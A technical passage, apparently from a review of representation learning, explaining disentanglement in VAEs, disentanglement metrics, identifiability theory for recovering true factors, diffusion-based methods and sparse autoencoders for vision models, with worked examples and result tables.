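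Rolínek and colleagues traced the alignment to a simplification in the standard encoder, which adds noise to each coordinate independently, mainly because this makes the calculation easy. For coordinates with little noise, the KL penalty depends on the noise almost entirely through $-\log \sigma_j^2$. With two coordinates, holding the penalty fixed therefore fixes the product $\sigma_1\sigma_2$ at some value $k$, and the encoder can make one coordinate more precise only by making the other less precise.

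Consider an image of two pixels and a linear decoder. The first coordinate changes only the first pixel, by 4 per unit, and the second changes only the second pixel, by 1 per unit. The noise adds an expected squared error of

$$16\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 \;\ge\; 8k ,$$

with equality when $\sigma_2 = 4\sigma_1$, which gives the more influential coordinate less noise. Now rotate the code by 45 degrees. Each coordinate changes the first pixel by about 2.8 and the second by about 0.7, with one sign reversed. The error becomes

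$$8.5\sigma_1^2 + 8.5\sigma_2^2 \;\ge\; 17k ,$$

more than twice as large for the same budget.

In general, the smallest possible error grows with the product of the lengths of the coordinates' effects on the image. Rotating the code cannot change the area (or volume) those effects span, so the product is smallest when they are perpendicular. This is close to principal component analysis (PCA), which describes data by perpendicular directions of greatest variation. In a nonlinear decoder, the argument applies to small changes around each image. The preference also depends on the effects having different sizes, because if both coordinates in the example changed their pixels by the same amount, every rotation would give the same minimum error.

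A control experiment supports this explanation. Rolínek and colleagues let the encoder correlate the noise in different coordinates, so that rotation again leaves the loss unchanged. On dSprites, the average disentanglement score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.33 for the usual β-VAE and 0.12 for the modified one, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder. But the mechanism pushes the coordinates toward perpendicular effects on the image, whether or not those effects are meaningful, so it finds the true factors only if they change the images in roughly perpendicular ways.

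### Measuring disentanglement

Chen and colleagues also introduced the mutual information gap (MIG). For each of $K$ known factors $v_k$, the two coordinates that carry the most information about the factor are $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$. Then

$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac1K \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{I(z_{(1)};v_k) - I(z_{(2)};v_k)}{H(v_k)} ,$$

where the entropy $H(v_k)$ is the total information in the factor. Suppose that colour has four equally likely values (2 bits) and shape has two (1 bit), and that a code with three coordinates carries the following information.

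| Factor | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_3$ | Gap divided by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour | 1.8 bits | 0.2 bits | 0 bits | (1.8 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.8 |
| shape | 0 bits | 0.7 bits | 0.6 bits | (0.7 − 0.6) / 1 = 0.1 |

The MIG is the average of 0.8 and 0.1, or 0.45. Shape scores low because two coordinates encode it, even though $z_3$ carries no information about colour.

The DCI score (for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) of Eastwood and Williams treats this case differently. A model learns to predict every factor from the code, and the researcher records how important each coordinate is for each prediction. If $p_j$ is the distribution of coordinate $j$'s importance over the $K$ factors, its disentanglement is

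$$D_j = 1 - \frac{H(p_j)}{\log K}.$$

The overall score averages these values, giving more weight to more important coordinates. A coordinate scores 1 if it matters only for shape, even if another coordinate also encodes shape. It scores 0.53 if 90% of its importance is for colour and 10% is for shape. Completeness measures whether each factor is concentrated in a few coordinates, and informativeness measures how well the code predicts the factors.

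The choice of metric can change which model scores higher. *From Core to Detail* (2026) describes a model that spreads each colour in Shapes3D evenly over a pair of coordinates. Three VAEs beat it on MIG, but it had the highest DCI disentanglement of the models tested, at 0.52 compared with 0.42 for β-TCVAE.

### The 12,000-model experiment

By 2018, papers regularly reported new methods that scored higher than β-VAE. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, tested whether these gains were dependable. They reimplemented six methods: β-VAE, Burgess and colleagues' version with growing capacity, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, and two variants of DIP-VAE, which pushes the overall distribution of codes towards one with independent coordinates. All had the same architecture and ten coordinates. They trained each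 method on seven data sets, with six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds, which determine chance elements of training such as the initial weights. They then scored the resulting 12,600 models on six metrics.

The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in scores on average. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A lucky run with a poor setting could often beat an unlucky run with a good one. No method was consistently best, so an improvement reported from a few runs on one data set may have little to do with the new loss.

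The variation matters more because researchers have no reliable way to recognise the good runs without labels. The metrics require the true factors, and quantities available without labels, such as reconstruction error, had no consistent relationship with the disentanglement scores. Locatello and colleagues also tried choosing a method and strength on one labelled data set and applying that choice to another. The table gives the percentage of trials, always with a new seed, in which the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model.

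| | Different data set | Same data set |
|---|---|---|
| Different metric | 54.9% | 62.6% |
| Same metric | 59.3% | 80.7% |

When both the metric and the data set changed, the transferred choice was barely better than chance.

The experiment also tested a practical argument for disentanglement, that a classifier should need fewer labelled examples if each factor has its own coordinate. For each model, Locatello and colleagues divided the accuracy of a classifier trained on 100 labelled examples by the accuracy of one trained on 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. They advise caution about this result because few of the models were well disentangled and the only task was to predict the factors.

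The penalties generally made the noisy codes less correlated, as intended, but for most methods the means, which are what researchers use, became more correlated as the penalty increased. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and their Evaluation* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) extended the experiment to more than 14,000 models and eight data sets and reached the same main conclusions. Both papers also prove that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without assumptions about the data and the model.

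### Replies to the experiment

Given that proof, some assumption must explain the high scores VAEs achieve. In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) argue that the assumption is met by the benchmark images, whose factors happen to coincide with the directions a VAE is biased toward. They tested this by changing the images slightly while leaving the factors intact. They took a well-disentangled model and a badly entangled one from several runs of β-VAE, then trained a network to add small patterns that made the images easier to reconstruct from the entangled code and harder from the disentangled one. New models trained on the altered Shapes3D images had the following average MIG scores over ten seeds.

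| Method | Original images | Altered images | Random noise of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

PCL, a method outside the VAE family, learns from the order of images in time. Its stable score suggests that the factors were still recoverable and that the alteration removed only the regularity that VAEs rely on. Zietlow and colleagues do not settle whether photographs have this regularity, so β-VAE's success on Shapes3D is weak evidence that it would find the factors in photographs.

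The benchmarks are also idealised. Shapes3D has 480,000 images and six factors, according to *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026), which still follows the 2019 protocol. That is one image for every combination of floor colour, wall colour, object colour, scale, shape and orientation, so the factors are independent. Factors in real data rarely are, and Kim and Mnih acknowledge that their definition of disentanglement suits synthetic data better than most realistic data.

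More constructive replies try to make good models easier to find. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point to a method by Duan and colleagues that selects models by their stability, without labels. They also recommend using a few labels or weaker forms of supervision, and cite later studies in which disentanglement did help with fair prediction and abstract visual reasoning. Some recent models also depend less on the random seed. On dSprites, the best model in *From Core to Detail* matched β-TCVAE's MIG with a tenth of the variation between seeds, although its DCI score was lower.

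### Disentangling with diffusion models

VAEs tend to produce blurry images, which limits their use on photographs. Recent work has therefore turned to diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and generate new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Diffusion models produce realistic images, but they have no short code whose coordinates a person could inspect.

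Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *DisDiff*, add such a code to a diffusion model that has already been trained. An encoder turns an image into $N$ vectors $z^1, \dots, z^N$, one for each factor to be discovered. At each denoising step, a decoder turns each vector into a separate correction to the image $x_t$, and the corrections add up:

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(z^1,\dots,z^N \mid x_t) = \sum_{c=1}^{N} \nabla_{x_t} \log p(z^c \mid x_t).$$

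Together, the corrections must restore the original image, so the vectors cannot leave out much. To keep the vectors separate, Yang and colleagues apply the correction for a single factor $c$ and encode the result again. The loss is lower when the new vector $c$ is close to that of the original image and the other vectors are close to those of an image made without the correction. Training uses no factor labels.

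*Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a related kind of generator. Flow matching trains a network to predict the velocity, $z_1 - z_0$, that carries a random vector $z_0$ along a straight line to an image's code $z_1$. A separate, pretrained image compressor produces the code. Another encoder extracts 20 factor vectors from the image, and attention divides the predicted velocity among them at each position. A penalty discourages overlap between different factors' shares.

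The next table gives their comparison with earlier methods. EncDiff feeds factor vectors to a diffusion model through attention, and DyGA is the method of *Disentangling Disentangled Representations* (2024). MPI3D-toy contains simple rendered scenes with seven factors, and CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. FID measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. TAD measures how well single coordinates isolate labelled attributes of the faces.

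| Method | DCI, Shapes3D | DCI, MPI3D-toy | TAD, CelebA | FID, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 96.3 |
| DisDiff | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 18.2 |
| EncDiff | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 14.8 |
| DyGA | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 12.1 |
| Chi and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 7.8 |

The newer methods do much better on rendered scenes, and their results vary less between runs. On Shapes3D, the standard deviation of the DCI score fell from 0.10 for FactorVAE to 0.03 for flow matching. Chi and colleagues could also transfer a single property, such as wall colour, by taking its factor vector from a second image. But the older and newer results aren't fully comparable, because the newer methods represent a factor with a whole vector, which the evaluation first compresses with PCA, and several rely on pretrained components.

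The architecture seems to contribute more than the overlap penalty. On MPI3D-toy, removing the penalty lowered the DCI score from 0.71 to 0.64, while replacing the attention that feeds the factor vectors into the network lowered it to 0.44. The score also rose with the number of vectors, from 0.28 with 5 to 0.65 with 10 and 0.76 with 30. But between 10 and 30, completeness fell from 0.61 to 0.57, which suggests that factors were becoming more spread out across vectors.

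Chi and colleagues also repeated the label-efficiency test. On Shapes3D, a classifier trained on 100 labelled examples kept 89% of the accuracy it reached with 10,000, compared with 73% for DisDiff. But across methods, label efficiency is still only loosely related to disentanglement. EncDiff's DCI score on MPI3D-toy is twice DisDiff's, yet both kept 70% of their accuracy.

The results on faces are harder to interpret. *InfoDiffusion* (2023) explains that TAD counts an attribute as captured if some coordinate detects it with an AUROC of at least 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For each captured attribute, TAD takes the difference in AUROC between the two best coordinates, then sums these differences. One attribute can therefore contribute at most about 0.5. A total of 0.91 could come from almost perfectly isolating two of CelebA's 40 labeled attributes, or from partly isolating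 a larger number. The low FID shows only that the generator makes convincing faces.

Some work on realistic data aims for a coarser separation. *DiffSDA* (2025) uses a diffusion model to divide video, audio and other time series into a static part and a part that changes over time. Unlike a single image, a sequence provides evidence for this division, because anything that stays the same from frame to frame can go into the static part.

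## When the true factors can be recovered from data

A method that finds the factors behind Shapes3D may fail on other images, and without labels nobody would notice. To rule this out, researchers try to prove that the data and a set of stated assumptions allow only one representation, apart from harmless changes such as reordering the coordinates or rescaling each one separately. Such a representation is called identifiable.

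The usual setting assumes that an unknown function $f$, the generator, turns a list of true factors $z$ into an image $x = f(z)$. A model trained only on the images is fitted with its own generator and its own distribution of codes, which together should reproduce the distribution of images. The factors are identifiable if every solution that meets the assumptions gives each true factor its own coordinate in the code. Proofs of identifiability usually assume unlimited data and perfect training, so they show what is possible in principle.

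### Why images alone are not enough

Suppose that images have two independent factors, $z_1$ and $z_2$, each with a standard normal distribution. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives a new code:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

The probability density of the original pair depends only on $z_1^2 + z_2^2$, which equals $u_1^2 + u_2^2$, so the new coordinates are also independent and standard normal. Each new coordinate mixes both factors. But a second generator that undoes the rotation and then applies $f$ produces the same distribution of images, so we cannot tell from any number of images which code is the true one.

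*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) describes recovering the true factors as an old problem in statistics, which can be solved if the generator is linear and the factors are non-Gaussian. For example, two independent factors spread evenly between −1 and 1 fill a square, and rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond. The rotated coordinates $u_1$ and $u_2$ are not independent, because $u_2$ has to be 0 when $u_1$ reaches its maximum of $\sqrt2$. Independent component analysis (ICA) therefore searches for the rotation that makes the coordinates independent. It recovers the original factors as long as no more than one of them is Gaussian.

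Nonlinear generators remove this advantage. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the generator can be any function, and they developed the result further in a 1999 article. One false solution uses an arbitrary measurement, such as the brightness of one pixel, as the first factor. The second factor is another pixel's brightness rank among all images with the same value of the first. This rank is spread evenly whatever the first value is, so the two are independent. Independence alone therefore can't distinguish a true factor from the brightness of an arbitrary pixel.

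The impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues applies the rotation argument to disentanglement. It covers any two or more independent factors with a probability density, and constructs a false code in four steps:

1. Replace each factor with its percentile, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile to the matching value of a standard normal distribution.
3. Rotate the result so that every new coordinate depends on every old one.
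4. Convert back to percentiles and then to the original distributions.

Suppose the factors are an object's position and brightness, both spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table compares two images that differ only in brightness.

| Position and brightness | As normal values | After rotation | New code |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.84, 0.50) | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) | (0.76, 0.24) |
| (0.84, 0.84) | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) | (0.92, 0.50) |

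When only one factor changes, both coordinates of the new code change. Yet the new code has the same distribution as the true factors, and infinitely many rotations produce such a code. The images alone cannot determine which of these codes generated them, so a method that uses only the images must return an entangled code for at least one of the possible sets of true factors.

Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility that disentanglement can work in practice, because real images may have structure that a method can use. The theorem means that a method needs assumptions about the model, to select one solution, and about the data, to make that solution the true one. The VAEs scored poorly on the altered Shapes3D images of Zietlow and colleagues because only the assumptions about the model held.

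### Changes over time and between groups

Data in which the distribution of the factors changes can rule out false codes. Suppose both factors in the first example have a variance of 1 in one part of a video, but $z_1$ has a variance of 4 in another. In the first part, the rotated code looks as good as the true one. In the second, the covariance of $u_1$ and $u_2$ is $(1 - 4)/2 = -1.5$, so they are no longer independent.

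Two well-known methods of nonlinear ICA rely on such changes. Time-contrastive learning divides a time series into segments, while the identifiable VAE (iVAE) uses any extra label that comes with the data. According to *Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026), both methods recover the individual factors if the generator is smooth and invertible, the factors are independent within each segment or label, and their distributions differ enough between segments or labels. For $d$ Gaussian factors, the last condition requires more than $2d$ segments or labels, or at least 21 for ten factors. PCL, whose scores held up on the altered Shapes3D, also learns from temporal structure.

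Wu proves that the factors can be recovered even if nobody has labelled the groups. The proof assumes that the factors follow a mixture of Gaussian distributions, one for each group, and that the generator is piecewise linear, like a ReLU network. A single Gaussian looks the same after certain rotations, but two Gaussians with different centres and shapes usually do not, so two groups can be enough. The boundaries between the linear pieces must also be visible in the data, and different pieces must not happen to turn different groups into the same distribution. Under these conditions, the data determine the vector of factors up to one linear transformation and a shift. Recovering the individual factors also requires them to be independent within each group.

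### Pairs of images and interventions

Pairs of images that differ in only a few factors can also be used to reject the rotated code. When only $z_2$ increases by 1, the true code changes by $(0, 1)$ and the rotated one by $(0.71, 0.71)$. A learning method that minimizes the number of coordinates that change will select the true axes. Locatello and colleagues proved in 2020 that, if the pairs are varied enough, knowing how many factors changed in each pair is enough to recover the true factors, even without knowing which ones changed. Their methods also learned disentangled representations reliably from such pairs on standard benchmarks. Outside a benchmark, somebody has to find or produce suitable pairs, and consecutive video frames may not qualify because many things can move at once.

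Causal representation learning deals with factors that influence each other. For example, the position of the sun affects the position of a shadow, so the two are not independent. The joint distribution of the factors is a product with one term per factor, which describes how that factor depends on its causes:

$$p(z) = \prod_i p_i(z_i \mid \text{causes of } z_i).$$

An intervention changes the term for one factor and leaves the others alone. Suppose that a researcher has two sets of images, made under two interventions that each give $z_i$ a new distribution and cut it off from its causes. All the other terms cancel when comparing the sets, leaving

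$$\log q(z) - \log \bar q(z) = \log q_i(z_i) - \log \bar q_i(z_i).$$

The difference depends on $z_i$ alone, whereas in a rotated code it would depend on several coordinates. A classifier trained to tell the two sets of images apart estimates this difference. The encoder can then learn a code in which only one coordinate affects the difference.

Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, list four conditions that such guarantees normally require: each intervention affects exactly one factor, interventions come in sufficiently different pairs, the images in each set are independent samples, and the number of factors is known. Their own theorem allows interventions on several unknown factors at once, but it guarantees only that the affected factors can be recovered as a block, separate from all the others but possibly mixed among themselves. The block must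 include the causes of every factor in it, and the interventions must together vary enough to cover it.

They tested both kinds of guarantee on images of a simulated robot arm with six joints, seen from two cameras. When the data met the stricter assumptions, the typical error in the recovered angles ranged from about 7 degrees for the best joint to 27 for the worst. This was roughly as accurate as a supervised method trained on about 6,500 labelled poses. Training used no labels, but the evaluation used 1,000 labelled samples to set the scale and offset of each coordinate. With the full set of labels, the supervised method had errors of at most 6 degrees.

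A harder test used images from continuous videos in which the arm moved towards a goal and other joints moved along with the target joint. The code also had more coordinates than there were factors. With a 32-number code, the coordinates set aside for the block explained 61% of the variation in the joint angles, compared with 23% when the network learned only to reconstruct images. The method concentrated information in the intended block even though the data violated the theorem's assumptions. This measure does not show whether each joint had its own coordinate.

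### Contrastive training and classification

Most vision networks learn by matching images or assigning labels, and under some assumptions this training also recovers the true factors. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 result by Zimmermann and colleagues on contrastive training. The result assumes that the differences between the factors of two matching images have no preferred direction. The probability that two images form a pair then depends only on the distance between their factors. A network that predicts the matches perfectly must reproduce these distances, so its code equals the true factors apart from a rotation, reflection or shift.

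The assumption is doubtful in practice. Random cropping changes an object's position and apparent size far more than its material, so the differences do have preferred directions. Nelson and colleagues also point out that nobody can check the assumption without knowing the true factors.

Reizinger and colleagues proved a related result in 2025 for cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. Under their assumptions about how the images arise, training on class labels recovers the factors up to a linear transformation. According to Nelson and colleagues, the Reizinger paper was the only one of these earlier studies to test a real model on real data. A linear readout could recover concepts from networks trained on ImageNet, but this did not clearly show disentanglement.

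Both theorems leave the factors mixed across coordinates. They would explain why linear probes and concept directions work, but they give no reason to expect individual coordinates to be interpretable. This fits the earlier observation that rotating CLIP's image and text vectors together leaves its loss unchanged.

### Factors with perpendicular effects

The theorems described so far use extra information or restrict the distribution of the factors. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, instead restrict how the factors affect the image. If $\partial f/\partial z_i$ is the list of changes in all pixels when factor $i$ increases slightly, they assume that

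$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i} \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} = 0$$

for any two different factors, at every point. Rolínek and colleagues had found that VAEs favour such perpendicular effects by accident. Simon and colleagues prove that, with some further conditions, only the true factors can have them.

Their first theorem assumes that the factors are independent and that at most one is Gaussian. The second allows dependent factors, provided that each has a bounded range and every combination of values is possible. The position of a ball on a rectangular field shows why every combination must be possible. Horizontal and vertical position affect the ball's location in perpendicular directions, but so do distance and angle from the centre. Only horizontal and vertical position can take every combination of values, because the largest distances occur only at angles that point to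 the corners.

Both proofs also need the generator to be invertible, well behaved at the ends of the factors' ranges, and real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness in which its behaviour in any small region determines it everywhere. Another condition concerns the directions in which the factors of two candidate generators act. If the relation between these directions stays the same, to every order, when each factor varies alone, it must also stay the same when several vary together. Simon and colleagues argue that an effect that appeared only when factors varied together would belong to no single factor. There is no obvious way to check this condition for photographs.

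The result is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the false codes no longer meet the assumptions. In the two-pixel example used earlier for VAEs, the true effects are $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The 45-degree rotation turns them into about $(2.8, 0.7)$ and $(-2.8, 0.7)$, whose dot product is −7.5 instead of 0. If both effects had a size of 1, the rotated ones would also be perpendicular, and only the distribution of the factors could rule them out. This is why the first theorem limits the number of Gaussian factors. The result relies on the kind of assumption about both model and data that Locatello and colleagues said was necessary, although Simon and colleagues present it as a challenge to the view that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible.

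To test the theorems, Simon and colleagues trained 720 normalising flows, which are invertible networks that learn a distribution. The data were lists of three, six or nine numbers produced from known factors by generators with perpendicular effects. Half of the networks had an additional penalty,

$$\sum_i \log \left\lVert \frac{\partial g}{\partial z_i} \right\rVert - \log |\det J| ,$$

where $g$ is the learned generator and $J$ is the matrix of all its effects. The penalty compares the product of the effects' lengths with the volume they span, and is zero only if they are perpendicular. In the two-pixel example, it is 0 for the true code and $\log(8.5/4) \approx 0.75$ for the rotated one. The next table gives results for six independent factors.

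| Model | Correlation with true factors | MIG | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| flow without penalty | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| flow with penalty | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| VAE | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.68 |

The flows with and without the penalty fitted the data about equally well, so a good fit is little evidence that a model has found the factors. Results were similar for dependent factors but worse with nine factors, where training more often got stuck in codes that folded over themselves. To prevent this, Simon and colleagues added a loss that keeps the code within the expected range, which requires some knowledge of the data.

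They did not apply the penalty to images, because computing every effect at each training step would take too much computation. For evidence from images, they removed a β-VAE's preference for perpendicular effects by replacing its independent noise with a more flexible distribution, while keeping the pressure towards independent coordinates. The average DCI disentanglement fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D. This agrees with the control experiment by Rolínek and colleagues and strengthens the case that independence is not enough. The experiment does not test whether photographs have factors with perpendicular effects.

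Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, treat perpendicular effects as one example of a broader idea, that factors are separate if they act on the image in separate ways. In their strictest version, no pixel responds to more than one factor, which also makes the effects perpendicular. A weaker version lets two factors affect some of the same pixels, as with shadows or partly hidden objects, as long as neither factor's set of pixels contains the other's. Under further conditions, the factors can be recovered in each version even if they are statistically dependent. Each recovered factor may be a block of several coordinates. For example, an object's position and colour affect many of the same pixels, so the strict version could separate two objects without separating one object's position from its colour.

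### Agreement between runs is not enough

Two networks trained separately may learn the same representation even if it mixes the true factors. Nelson and colleagues therefore distinguish statistical identifiability, in which repeated training gives the same representation up to a simple transformation, from structural identifiability, in which the representation matches the true factors. A method that always produced the same mixture of position and brightness would have only statistical identifiability.

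The activations of two classifiers can agree even without any assumption about true factors. If the classifiers assign the same probabilities to every image, their scores $Wh$ and $W'h'$, computed from their last activation vectors $h$ and $h'$, can differ only by an amount shared by all classes. With enough varied classes, $h$ must then be a linear transformation of $h'$ plus a shift. Nelson and colleagues extend this kind of result to earlier layers, where the rest of the network is nonlinear. If the rest of the network preserved distances exactly, two codes with the same outputs could differ only by a rotation, reflection or shift. If it distorts distances slightly, the codes can also differ by a small amount that grows with the distortion.

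Agreement is therefore easier to obtain than disentanglement, though some methods lack even that, such as sparse autoencoders that learn different features from different random seeds. To remove the remaining rotation, Nelson and colleagues recommend applying ICA after training:

1. Train an ordinary autoencoder, with a penalty on large weights that helps to limit distortion.
2. Rescale and rotate its codes so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is called whitening.
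3. Rotate them again to make each coordinate as far from Gaussian as possible.

The last step works because a mixture of independent factors is usually more Gaussian than the factors themselves. It finds the true factors only if they are independent and non-Gaussian, the generator approximately preserves distances, and the autoencoder reconstructs its input perfectly.

The recipe made separately trained networks agree better without using paired examples. It removed 59% as much mismatch as the best possible rotation for one pair of masked autoencoders, and 40% as much for a pair of ResNet-18 classifiers. The table below shows agreement with the true factors as a modularity score, which is higher when each coordinate carries information about only one factor.

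| Data set | Autoencoder | Autoencoder with ICA | β-VAE | β-TCVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Falcor3D | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Isaac3D | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| MPI3D | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

ICA greatly improved the results on the three sets of rendered images but barely changed the score on MPI3D, which contains real images of a robotics set-up. All the methods had the advantage of using labels to choose the best settings, which would not be possible on unlabelled photographs. ICA was also worse than β-TCVAE at storing each factor in only a few coordinates, scoring 0.40 on average compared with 0.59.

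Nelson and colleagues also applied ICA to a large masked autoencoder trained on microscope images of cells, to separate the effects of genetic changes from technical differences between batches of images. For the gene MTOR, a classifier tested on new batches detected the change with an AUROC of 0.663 from the original vectors, 0.690 after whitening and 0.705 after ICA. Replacing ICA with a random rotation gave 0.679, so the choice of rotation mattered, though the gain was small. There is no list of true factors for these cells, so the test cannot establish whether the more useful ICA coordinates match them.

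### Do photographs meet these assumptions?

Many of the theorems require an invertible generator, but the process that produces photographs often isn't invertible. If one object completely hides another, no encoder can recover the hidden object's position from the image. Swapping two identical objects changes the factors but not the image. Theorems by Wu and by Matthes and colleagues allow some non-invertible generators, although in those cases Wu's theorem recovers the generator, not the exact factors behind each image.

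Independence is also unrealistic. Simon and colleagues require only that every combination of factor values be possible, which is a weaker condition. In their example, altitude and temperature are correlated but can vary separately, as in a heated room on a mountain. A collection of photographs may still contain few or no such cases, and they accept that a finite data set may not include every possible combination.

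Perpendicular effects seem plausible for some factors. Moving a white square to the right adds white pixels on one side and removes them on the other, while enlarging it adds them on every side. The contributions from the left and right sides cancel in the dot product, so the effects are perpendicular. But brightening a lamp and painting an object a lighter colour both brighten the object's pixels, so their effects are not perpendicular. People easily think of lighting and paint as separate, yet they do not count as separate factors under this assumption. Simon and colleagues treat perpendicular effects as part of the definition of a concept, so they would not regard this as a failed prediction.

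A recovered factor can also differ from the one a person would choose. In images of a single patch of colour, for example, the red, green and blue values each change their own colour channel, and every combination is possible. Under Simon and colleagues' second theorem, the true factors are therefore red, green and blue, but most people find it easier to describe a colour by its hue and brightness.

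## Splitting a trained network's activations into sparse features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each activation vector of an existing network, such as CLIP or DINOv2, as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. It leaves the network unchanged, whereas methods for recovering true factors usually train a new network and look for a small number of factors. If the network stores features in superposition, an SAE may find their directions without anyone specifying beforehand what they represent, but there is no general guarantee that it will. Most of the evidence therefore comes from looking at what the learned features respond to and from changing them to see what happens.

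### From an activation vector to a sparse code

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use a typical design. They run ImageNet photographs through a vision transformer and collect the activation vectors of randomly chosen patches at one layer. After subtracting the average vector and scaling each result to length 1, they train the SAE on these vectors. For a vector $x$, it computes a code $f(x)$ and a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

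$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

For CLIP, $x$ has 768 coordinates and the code has 24,576 entries. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction of the dictionary, and the matching entry of the code is the amount of that direction in the reconstruction. The two vectors $b$ are learned offsets. Training minimises

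$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x) .$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, called an L1 penalty, pushes most entries of the code to zero. The directions are usually fixed at length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the code and lengthening the directions.

Suppose the dictionary consists of the three directions, 120 degrees apart, from the earlier superposition example. The encoder uses the same directions, and the offsets are zero. The activation vector $(-0.8, 1.8)$ then gives the following code.

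| Direction | Dot product with the vector | Entry of the code |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −0.80 | 0 |
| (−0.5, 0.87) | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| (−0.5, −0.87) | −1.16 | 0 |

Both coordinates of the original vector are nonzero, but only one of the code's three entries is. The reconstruction is $1.96 \times (-0.5, 0.87)$, or about $(-0.98, 1.70)$, with a squared error of about 0.04. If the second direction stands for "wheel", a person can read the code as "a wheel, with strength 1.96", which they could not tell from the two original numbers.

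To find out what a feature responds to, researchers run many images through the network and the SAE and look at the ones where the feature's entry is largest. With an SAE trained on patches, they can also make a heatmap by colouring each patch according to the size of the entry. Stevens and colleagues built a tool that finds features from patches a person marks, such as those covering the wing of a blue jay. The tool adds up the patches' codes, picks the largest entries and shows other images that strongly activate the same features.

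An SAE can also work on the class token, as Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) showed with DINOv2 in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*. The class token has no position in the image, so they needed a separate method to estimate which regions had activated a feature.

### How different versions enforce sparsity

As a side effect, the L1 penalty makes active entries too small. In the example, with the directions fixed, the loss for the active entry $z$ is $(1.96 - z)^2 + \lambda z$ plus a constant. This loss is smallest at $z = 1.96 - \lambda/2$, so raising $\lambda$ shrinks the entry further.

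The penalty also controls the number of active features only indirectly. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tried penalty strengths from $10^{-12}$ to 1. They report 300 to 700 active features per patch in CLIP, with the most in the centre of the image, compared with 20 to 50 per word or word fragment for SAEs trained on the language model GPT-2. A list of several hundred features is hardly simpler than the 768-coordinate vector it describes, even if each feature is easy to understand.

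TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest entries of the code. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) cites evidence that they are easier to train than ReLU versions and reconstruct activations better. But they use the same number of features for every input, whether it shows an empty sky or a crowded street. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) relaxes this by keeping the $n \times k$ largest entries across a batch of $n$ inputs. The next table compares the two methods for a batch of two patches, with $k = 2$ and four features.

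| Patch | Encoder outputs | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| sky | 2.0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 2.0, 0.3 | 2.0 |
| street | 1.8, 1.5, 1.2, 0.9 | 1.8, 1.5 | 1.8, 1.5, 1.2 |

With BatchTopK, the code for one patch depends on the other patches in the batch. After training, a fixed threshold therefore replaces the batch-wide selection. This threshold is the smallest entry kept in each batch (1.2 in this one), averaged over batches.

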